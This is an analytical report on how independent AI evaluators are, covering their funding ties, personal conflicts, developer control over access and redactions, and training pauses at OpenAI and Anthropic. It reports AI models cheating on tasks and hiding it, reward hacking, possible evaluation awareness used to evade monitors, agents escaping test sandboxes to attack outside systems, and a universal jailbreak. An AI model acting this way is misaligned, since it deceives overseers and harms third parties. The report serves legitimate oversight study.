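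A tester can also have a financial tie to a competitor of the company it assesses. Goodfire sells tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Anthropic invested in its April 2025 funding round. OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its four embedded assessors, alongside Apollo, METR and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026). If Anthropic still holds its shares, a company it partly owns will be looking inside its main rival's models. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) notes that the public announcements establish the investment and the assessment, but not whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

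Goodfire has a reason to please OpenAI too. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale. That is some evidence of independence, but OpenAI could make another offer, and Goodfire's investors would have a lot to gain from one. So Goodfire has one possible reason to find fault with OpenAI and another to stay on good terms, and there's no reason to expect them to cancel out.

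These ties may do limited damage in this case, because the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. The work covers monitoring and debugging training runs, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI's engineers can test whether a debugging suggestion helps, while the public has no similar way to check a verdict that a model is safe. The Anthropic investment and the reported takeover interest will matter much more if anyone cites Goodfire's work as independent assurance.

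### Jobs, marriages and friends

The best-documented case of a job offer during an assessment comes from METR's 2026 study of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's disclosures. One team member had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so one member's judgment could have had a real effect on the result.

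An evaluator who hopes for a job could bias a result without falsifying anything. METR had to decide which models to include, which period to use as a baseline and how to interpret its interviews with staff. Its estimate was so close to Anthropic's threshold that a slight bias in one of those choices could have changed whether the company appeared to have crossed it. A reviewer can rerun the calculations, but would find it much harder to notice that an interviewer didn't ask a follow-up question.

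It's not clear which answer the employer, Anthropic, would have preferred. A high estimate was awkward for its safety policy, because it suggested the company had reached a threshold that it said in August it had not reached. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that its models were improving twice as fast as before.

METR's published work on Anthropic makes it hard to believe that evaluators simply trade leniency for jobs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but disputed its confidence that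 they had not crossed the early warning threshold. Six months earlier, METR (2026) had been blunter about the February risk report. It did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, and it criticised the survey of model use for its sample size, framing and lack of detailed questions. These publications can't show what an evaluator with no ties to Anthropic would have written.

People also move from developers to evaluators. Bak-Coleman points to Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and was then credited with work on evaluations and infrastructure in a METR report that covered OpenAI. He also cites Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and contributed to its published safety documentation for GPT-4o. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model. A former employee may keep shares, loyalties or confidential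 knowledge, or may have left with a grievance. But evaluators also have a reason to hire former employees, because they know where a company keeps evidence that could embarrass it.

Testers can also have ties to developers through marriage. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR, which investigated the incident, says he joined after its work had ended. It would still matter if he and OpenAI discussed the seat during the investigation, but there is no public evidence that they did.

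Christiano's career shows how small the field is. He worked at OpenAI, founded the organisation from which METR grew, and later headed AI safety at the US government's institute. A rule excluding everyone with a past connection to him would exclude a good part of the field.

Personal ties are harder to regulate than business ties because they involve no contract. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had dated or lived with the people being audited would generally be considered conflicted. He argues that by this standard METR would probably have to stop assessing Anthropic altogether.

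A social tie can bias an evaluator who suppresses nothing, because a friend's explanation may seem more reasonable than a stranger's and the evaluator may stop asking questions sooner. Much of the evidence about AI research inside a company consists of employees' opinions about how much the models help them, so this bias could easily affect how evaluators judge it. But employees may also speak more frankly to people they know.

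### How good are the evaluators' answers?

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. That is a good reason not to bar every former employee from testing, since an assessor who has never trained a large model may miss what an insider would quickly notice. The shortage of experts explains why testers have ties to developers, but it doesn't make those ties harmless. It also strengthens some of them, because a company that is short of the same experts has good reason to offer them jobs.

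Disclosure helps more. The public knows about the job talks at Anthropic and the sources of Transluce's donations because METR and Transluce published them. FrontierMath shows what can happen without disclosure. Still, a reader who learns that one company's employees provided a third of an evaluator's revenue doesn't know how much to adjust the evaluator's findings. The information is most useful to somebody who can repeat the test or compare its result with another tester's. When a company has redacted most of the evidence, outsiders can do neither, so they must rely on the evaluator's reputation.

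Recusal works best for an individual's conflicts of interest. Transluce requires staff to report potential conflicts and, at a minimum, bars anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that developer's systems. This includes interests held through a spouse, partner or dependant. In the job-talks case, METR took the milder step of adding a reviewer. Neither method can deal with an interest that the whole organisation shares. Even if Transluce recused every employee with Anthropic shares, the remaining staff would still be paid from a budget that Anthropic employees helped to fund.

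OpenAI does some of the screening itself. It must approve the Transluce staff who will work inside the company, and it can check them for conflicts of interest and security risks. This makes sense as a guard against spies for competitors, but it is less useful for finding testers who are too friendly to OpenAI, since OpenAI has little reason to object to them.

Bak-Coleman's main argument is about how this looks to the public. He uses METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of the staff's conflicts would trust an assessment materially less. He then asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, a charity with oil money backed the evaluators, and staff moved freely among them. Most people would trust those evaluators less, and the comparison is fair as far as appearances go.

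Bak-Coleman's evidence doesn't show how much the ties have changed any result. His map of connections treats a former adviser, a current donor and a shared board member much alike, although some could affect a test far more than others. For example, he notes that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was once a founding adviser to Transluce. That link is a reason to doubt that the two evaluators would criticise each other, but it is weak evidence about whether either would go easy on OpenAI. Bak-Coleman also says that he relied heavily on AI to build the map, and asks readers to report errors.

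The criticism applies most strongly to anyone who uses "independent" as a yes-or-no label. METR is more independent of Anthropic than Anthropic's own staff are, but less independent than an auditor with no friends, former colleagues or job prospects there. People relying on METR's findings need to know which comparison "independent" refers to.

### Do government institutes escape these ties?

A government institute can pay its staff from taxes, so it needs neither donors nor customers. The UK's AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that outside testers would often have legitimacy because they lack conflicts of interest, "including in choosing which risks to evaluate for". It also hoped that testers would act as a "constructive partner" to developers and help them improve their safeguards. These two roles can conflict, because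 a tester that has spent months helping a company fix its safeguards may not be the best judge of whether the fixes worked.

Ministers also influence which risks an institute studies. When the British government renamed its institute in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security", it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, the government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services, and it reached a similar understanding with OpenAI that July. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. So the British government wants AI companies to invest, hopes to use their products and employs the people who test those products. A minister who had just praised a company's investment would not welcome an alarming report about that company, but no public evidence shows that these interests have softened a test.

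The American institute has an explicit national mission. When the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI in June 2025, the department asked it to evaluate foreign adversaries' systems as well as American ones, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That September, CAISI published an evaluation which found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security. The findings may well be accurate, but defending American companies abroad gives CAISI a reason to publicise the weaknesses of Chinese models more readily than those of American ones. Its choice of what to publish could be lopsided even if each report is correct.

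Government institutes recruit from the same small pool as everyone else. Geoffrey Irving, who became research director of the UK institute soon after it was set up, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Government institutes aren't always well funded, either. METR's share of the Audacious Project grant was larger than the sum Congress set aside for the American institute in 2024. Political appointments add further uncertainty. Transformer's April 2026 newsletter *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that CAISI was about to get a new director, Chris Fall. A director whose superiors can replace them also has career reasons to be cautious about displeasing the government.

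These interests at least differ from those of the non-profits. The British government gains little by flattering Anthropic's donors, and METR has little reason to promote British industry. If the two separately reached the same conclusion, it would be harder to blame a shared bias. But the UK institute is one of METR's funders and its research partner, so their agreement counts for somewhat less than two independent opinions.

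## How far do developers control what is tested and published?

Even a tester with no financial tie to a developer can't test an unreleased model until the developer provides it. The developer therefore decides whether to invite a tester, which one to invite, which version of the model to supply, how early and for how long to supply it, what access to give, and what the tester may publish. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that frontier companies largely dictate the whole process, including the interpretation of the results. Some of these choices can change the tester's verdict, while others only prevent anyone else from checking it.

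### Choosing the tester and the model

Outside evaluations typically happen because a company agrees to them or pays for them. If it does neither, the only evaluation is its own. In 2024, Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to report that it had recently given an unreleased model to an independent group that tests for dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum now describes outside assessments as particularly valuable for models near a capability threshold, but regards them as a complement to a company's internal process, not a replacement.

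A company may also be able to withdraw after it has accepted a tester. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Any participating company could leave without public disclosure until it had approved the release of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether any did. If companies with alarming evidence are more likely to leave, the ones that remain will look safer than the industry as a whole.

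The choice of tester determines which dangers anyone looks for. According to Transformer, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, SecureBio reported that the model could help troubleshoot laboratory virology at above expert level, while the UK's AISI reported a way around the model's safeguards. Each group found the kind of problem it was equipped to find, so if OpenAI had invited only SecureBio, the public might never have heard about the weakness in the safeguards.

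Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, with Hugging Face among the organisations in early talks. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in frontier models, hold no equity in the company they assess, and not depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are reasonable, but Anthropic judges who meets them, and Accenture is also its business partner.

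A developer can also influence the result by choosing which version of the model to supply. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters around them. A tester who gets only that version may mistake a refusal for an inability and report that the model is below a capability threshold, when someone who stole the model and removed the safeguards would find it well above. Google DeepMind gave outside groups its Gemini 1.0 Ultra model with the safety training and filters in place, didn't let them train it further, and published no results from their tests. The Alignment Research Center had worked under similar limits on GPT-4.

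OpenAI gave METR more access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, providing both the final version and a "railfree" one, apparently with its guardrails removed. Testers need a version without guardrails to measure what the model can do, and the exact configuration the public will use to test the safeguards. The developer may still be changing that configuration in the last days before launch.

### Why a test of the finished model comes too late

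Most outside tests take place shortly before release, after the developer has trained the model. Suppose a company finishes training at the end of April, immediately starts using the model internally, and gives testers access for the last three weeks of June before a July release. By the time the testers report, staff have been using the model for two months. The company can still delay the release or add safeguards in response, but it is too late to halt the training that produced the model or undo anything the model did inside the company in May.

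This matters most for a threshold on automated AI research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that one of the most useful dates in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was the day a model became available to most employees. A model can help build its successor while the public still thinks an older model is the latest. Thieves could also steal a model before its release. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, and that testing them only before deployment is therefore inadequate for managing the risk.

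A less obvious problem with waiting for the finished model is that good behaviour in a final test may mean either that training removed the model's bad tendencies or that the model learned to hide them. METR faced a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on tasks and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches such behaviour would probably catch worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would be more worried in one respect, because the model might have got better at evading the monitors. METR concluded that a traditional test before deployment could not settle this, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

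The UK AISI recommends testing at intervals throughout a model's life, with a new round when a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks, when the developer adds a tool or makes a large update, or when outside research reveals new ways to draw out a model's abilities. Apollo proposes that outsiders assess training runs directly. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR tested the most capable models that each company was using internally at the time, whether or not the company planned to release them, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically.

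Each round of testing during training takes up the developer's time, and its results soon go out of date because the model's abilities keep changing. But a rule that is supposed to halt development, such as OpenAI's Critical clause, needs results before development ends, because a test of the finished model can at best affect the training of the next one.

### Short deadlines and narrow access

Reviewers' access to frontier models before release has ranged from none to more than 20 business days, with some getting less than a week. Reviewers with only a few days mostly have to run tests they already have, while those with longer can design new ones, fix any that fail and run them again. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of "razor-thin" deadlines and of developers limiting what evaluators could learn about the models. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists METR,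 Apollo and the American government's CAISI as evaluators that lack the time and model access needed for rigorous tests.

The deadline for a test can change its result. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and a team has a 10% chance of finding it on any given day. The team has a 41% chance of finding it within five days and an 88% chance within 20 days. A developer who allows only five days is therefore more likely than not to receive a clean report on the flawed model, even if nobody hides anything. A statement that testers found no problem means little unless readers know how many days the testers had.

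More time doesn't help testers much if they have too little access to the model. In black-box testing, they can only send it prompts and read its answers. This has always been limiting, but it becomes a bigger problem as models develop what Apollo Research (2026) calls evaluation awareness, the ability to distinguish a test from real use and adjust their behaviour. A deceptive model with that ability could look harmless in the test and act differently afterwards. Apollo concludes that outside evaluators need deeper access, including "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings.

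OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers. METR observed reasoning about the test environment and found so much cheating that its estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it detected and scored the cheating. A tester who saw only final answers could easily have credited the model with tasks it had cheated on, or missed signs that it had detected that it was being tested.

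METR had much broader access at Anthropic, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics. Brinsa reports that this exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, so its assessment of them relied partly on the company's own records.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped from the study a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities work. METR had not reached a conclusion, so there's no reason to think Anthropic hid a bad result. But a company that says it takes safety seriously could learn and reveal a lot through such a check, and the public still has no verified answer.

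### Three sets of publishing terms

The terms on which METR published its work changed a good deal during 2026, and they didn't steadily improve.

| | Frontier Risk Report, May | GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Anthropic assessment, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Companies could not approve the public report | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post | METR controlled its methods and conclusions |
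| What the developer could remove | Any non-public information about itself | Non-public information, and conclusions about risk that depended on it | Any non-public information |
| What METR could reveal about removals | METR noted only those it judged highly relevant to its conclusions | METR disclosed OpenAI's rights and how OpenAI had used them | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
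| Control over the evidence | Any company could leave silently | OpenAI decided what to share | Anthropic could decline requests |
| Reported effect | Some supporting details removed, and some unflattering claims left out | No change to conclusions or tone | Most of the evidence METR found most informative removed |

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check METR's post for confidential material but would not try to approve its conclusions about safety. OpenAI apparently kept to this, but it had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. An informal understanding is most likely to fail when a tester finds something that would stop a launch, and METR found nothing of that kind in this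 case.

OpenAI had reviewed METR's work on GPT-5 in 2025 as well. Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that the published version left out details of a checklist of assurances from the company, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He wrote that none of these omissions affected METR's conclusions or tone. Such a list puts almost no burden on a developer and lets readers know roughly what kind of evidence they are missing.

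METR had more editorial freedom with the Frontier Risk Report than with the GPT-5.6 Sol post, which came out a month later. Participants received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made only small edits for accuracy or to add information. METR called this a "meaningful improvement" on earlier arrangements. Yet companies removed what METR described as interesting details that supported its main claims. METR didn't mention these removals in its summary because it thought them too minor. It acknowledged that this judgment was subjective, and readers can't check it.

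In November, METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about Anthropic, but not most of the evidence behind them. It added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR explained that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

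METR gained control of its conclusions and a clearer right to disclose redactions. It also saw more than before, which partly explains the large redactions. Testers can often publish the results of tasks they run on a model themselves, but a report based on a company's internal files will contain many of the company's secrets. Even if most of the best evidence is redacted from such a report, the public may still learn more from it than from a test of the finished model.

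The developer's power to decide what counts as confidential shrank much less. In mid-October Anthropic announced narrower terms for evaluators working inside the company. It gave up any veto and limited redactions to predefined categories, though EconoTimes reports that Anthropic decides what falls within them. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reported that the categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. METR's November assessment, which began in August, still described a right to redact any non-public information.

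Five days after that announcement, METR published a review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the entire review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed the veto right and explained that they had started before the new terms. They saw only the internal risk report and had none of the deeper access. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

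The August risk report also shows how much a developer can change readers' impressions through what it publishes. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a doubling and thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the speedup had exceeded a doubling. The public statement was defensible as a best guess, but it left out the uncertainty readers needed to judge whether the company was about to cross its own threshold. The public learned of that uncertainty only because an outsider had read both versions.

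### The cost of losing access

METR doesn't need developers' money to survive. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it depends on developers for access to unreleased models and interviews with the people who trained them. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to take part in the next one without explaining why.

METR has been unusually frank about how this affects its work. It wrote in the Frontier Risk Report that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced both the project's design and smaller judgments. The results included the silent exit option and a "relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

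Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is ordinary good editing, and METR stands by its conclusions. But someone has to judge which claims are weak and irrelevant, and a tester who needs to be invited back may hold criticism to a higher standard than praise. The lack of comparisons is a more definite loss. Regulators, customers and prospective employees would want to know which of the four companies had the worst controls, and a shared report was an unusually good opportunity to find out.

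*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pressure in more general terms. It distinguishes the authority to design an evaluation from control of the computing power, data, money and models needed to run it. In its study of twelve African evaluation projects, groups that had the authority but not the control never achieved more than partial independence. The paper also discusses earlier work on how researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might endanger their access, even when nobody censors them. METR is far richer than those groups, but it is in much the same position when it studies an unreleased model, because it chooses the questions while the company controls what it needs to answer them.

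Criticising a developer does not always end an evaluator's access. Three months after METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report, the company let it begin a much deeper assessment. But this is only one company, and its chief executive was publicly calling for more outside scrutiny at the time, so shutting METR out would have been embarrassing. METR noted in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

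### GPT-5.5 and the limits of government testers

Government institutes have more standing than a charity, but most also depend on developers to grant access voluntarily, and none of the main ones can block a model's release. Both limits applied when the UK's AISI tested GPT-5.5. AISI judged the model the most capable in the world on individual cyber tasks. GPT-5.5 could also complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours.

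Anthropic had kept its comparable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public. OpenAI chose to release GPT-5.5 widely and rely on safeguards to block dangerous cyber requests from anyone it had not vetted. AISI also tested those safeguards, and its experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. A universal jailbreak is a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests.

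OpenAI replied that it had addressed the problem. It said its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But AISI could not verify how well that configuration worked. OpenAI released the model, and it had no obligation to wait for AISI or follow its advice.

Transformer, whose account of the dispute is openly critical, took this as proof that the public was relying on OpenAI's word. That's true of the final safeguards, but it doesn't show that they failed, and OpenAI had a second line of defence in monitoring users and banning suspicious accounts. Still, blocking jailbreaks that testers have already verified is easier than withstanding a new attempt by the people who broke the previous version in six hours. A second attempt of the same length would have added little work to a major launch. Even if AISI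 had made one and succeeded, it could only have told OpenAI, and perhaps the public, that the model wasn't ready.

A parliamentary committee has also failed to obtain withheld evidence. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. She also agreed that METR's findings were serious and that the committee was right to examine them.

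### Which controls do the developers' reasons justify?

Developers defend these controls mainly by citing trade secrets, security and the danger of misuse. These concerns are real, but each justifies much narrower restrictions than developers have often imposed.

The redactions in November were mainly meant to protect trade secrets. Anthropic said they removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is partly a safety argument, because the information would help careless companies as well as careful ones. But a company would also want to withhold it for commercial reasons. Outsiders can't tell the two motives apart, but they don't have to if someone they trust can read the redacted passages and check the reason given for each.

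METR has already done this on a small scale. In its March 2026 review of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, METR (2026) examined all five of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic had attributed four to intellectual property and one to "public safety". METR found these labels broadly appropriate but made two small corrections. One of the four passages was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property, and METR would have added operational security as a reason for the fifth redaction. The review shows that a tester can check a developer's reasons for secrecy without disclosing the redacted text.

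Apollo Research argues from this that an outside assessor can review sensitive details of a training run and publish only its conclusion, which makes the developer's claims more credible with little downside. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants much more published. She argues that if evaluators publish only high-level judgments, nobody can tell a competent and tough evaluator from a friendly one. Published evidence would also let other developers copy good safety practices and let scientists outside the industry form their own views.

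Cotra's position is the stronger one where the science is unsettled. A conclusion is enough when a tester checks something with an agreed method, such as whether a company kept a log. There is no agreed method for deciding how much AI has accelerated a company's research, so readers need to see how the tester weighed the evidence. Cotra accepts that some redactions are inevitable and that METR itself has not published some material, including the prompts it used to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

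Developers have good security reasons to care where testers keep their information, and not to share training secrets with every organisation that asks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and used a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses.

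That risk justifies vetting staff, supplying secure laptops and keeping the most sensitive files on the developer's premises, but not refusing deep access altogether. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss technical safeguards for remote evaluations that go beyond black-box testing. Evaluators need privacy too, because they have to keep their test questions from the developer, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. Doing all the testing on the developer's machines better protects the developer's secrets but may expose the test questions.

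The risk of misuse is the strongest reason for withholding certain details of a test. Only a small group needs the exact prompt that breaks a model's safeguards, or the laboratory advice the model gives on a dangerous virus. But this risk hardly ever justifies withholding the result, because the public can learn that such a prompt exists, and that experts found it in six hours, without learning the prompt.

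A conclusion can sometimes reveal a secret by itself, for instance by revealing to competitors that a technique they had abandoned works after all. A developer might then reasonably ask for different wording, but that is much narrower than a general right to approve a report. METR considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental leaks, and developers can do that without any power over the tester's opinion of the risk.

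None of the three reasons supports a silent exit, since a statement that a company has withdrawn contains no trade secret. Nor do they support a deadline of a few days or a refusal to allow a retest. A developer does lose money through delay, and perhaps its lead over a competitor. That interest is genuine, but outside testing is supposed to protect the public from it. The refusal to Byrne's committee is harder to judge. Publishing Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress might well help its competitors, but White gave no reason why a few members of Parliament couldn't read them in confidence.

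## Have test results ever slowed or stopped training?

The public record contains one clear case of a capability test slowing the training of a frontier model. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra after evaluations suggested that the model might be able to break into well-defended computer systems on its own. OpenAI ran those evaluations and decided how to respond. There is no public case of an outside evaluator's finding alone stopping a training run.

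Developers slowed training several other times in 2026, mostly during reinforcement learning. This phase follows pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Many of those tasks involve running code and using tools, so a capable model can do damage before its training is over.

### OpenAI's July pause followed an incident

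OpenAI's agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when they broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that executed code in contained spaces for training runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company restored the service with significant new restrictions. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

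Some research continued during the pause. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff checked the suspended jobs one at a time, and some resumed under the new controls. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models went to testing safety and security improvements. OpenAI paused because of what its agents had done, not because of a capability threshold, and Astra was not one of the models involved.

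### The August tests restricted Astra, but computing moved elsewhere

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how several days of internal evaluations of Astra, backed by expert assessments, led the company to conclude on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. The next day, OpenAI paused all Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's framework required the slowdown.

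OpenAI responded quickly, without waiting for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold. The restrictions were also expensive. OpenAI began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, and it estimates that such monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

The restrictions had little effect on the total amount of training, however. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI calculated that the increase offset about 85% of the decrease. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about 25.5% of the computing power for the reinforcement learning in its analysis before the restrictions, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

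OpenAI thinks researchers moved some of their work to other models, and staff also told the company this. But the figures cover only one week, and the July pause had probably just ended, so some of the rise in computing for other models may have been a recovery from that pause.

Moving researchers to weaker models was a sensible response if the danger was that Astra would attack something or that somebody would steal it. But if AI was improving too fast for safety research to keep up, the restriction achieved very little, because work on other models could still help OpenAI build Astra's successor. Only a limit on a company's total research computing would have prevented the shift.

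OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was for future versions of Astra, on hold for longer. On 18 August, while the run was still on hold, the company cited both the incident and the test evidence as reasons for slowing down. It restarted the run on 28 August. The tests probably contributed to the delay, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how long the incident alone would have delayed it.

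### Did Astra deserve its "Critical" rating?

A model qualifies as Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

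On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, staff made a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. On this test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

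This is strong evidence of the first ability, though one browser and one operating system are a small sample of "many" critical systems. Outside results are consistent with it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on its hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with Astra, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards, but in this case confirming the rating required almost no further halt. OpenAI had already written new security requirements and moved some of the work into compliant environments, and it had restarted the large run four days before the confirmation. It announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. On a favourable reading, OpenAI applied the rule early, while the rating was still uncertain. But the company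 also chose when to make the rating official, and did so only once it was ready to proceed.

The UK's AISI provided evidence about the second ability in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes at an estimated cost of $50.

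AISI considers the results to support the Critical rating for both models, and they do, with some reservations. Testing with the safeguards off was right for a capability rating. The lack of a security team matters more, since real defenders might notice an intruder within five hours. A setup error also gave the models a head start, which is a problem because the definition requires an attack from start to finish. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure suggests that the network was not easy to attack.

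The December tests came three months after OpenAI had rated and released Astra, so they could confirm its decision but not prompt it. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the official response was aimed at potential victims, with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

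### Anthropic slowed down without a capability threshold

Anthropic's slowdowns began in February, when it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Staff had noticed signs of reward hacking, which means finding ways to earn a reward without completing the task. The model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from before the model had learned these habits and changed the training tasks.

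In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which models practise tasks, for about a month. It had been creating environments faster than it could check them, and during the freeze it flagged problems in more than 10% of those in use. A later experiment suggests such flaws can be dangerous. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, the model went on to attack simulated computer systems to get high scores.

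A longer pause followed security incidents that summer. On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases of Claude models entering real computer systems during cyber evaluations, and on 4 August AISI reported another from its own testing. Anthropic suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks while it built monitoring that could block an escape attempt. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that the company had previously seen no immediate need to pause training over advancing capabilities, as long as it followed its own safety rules.

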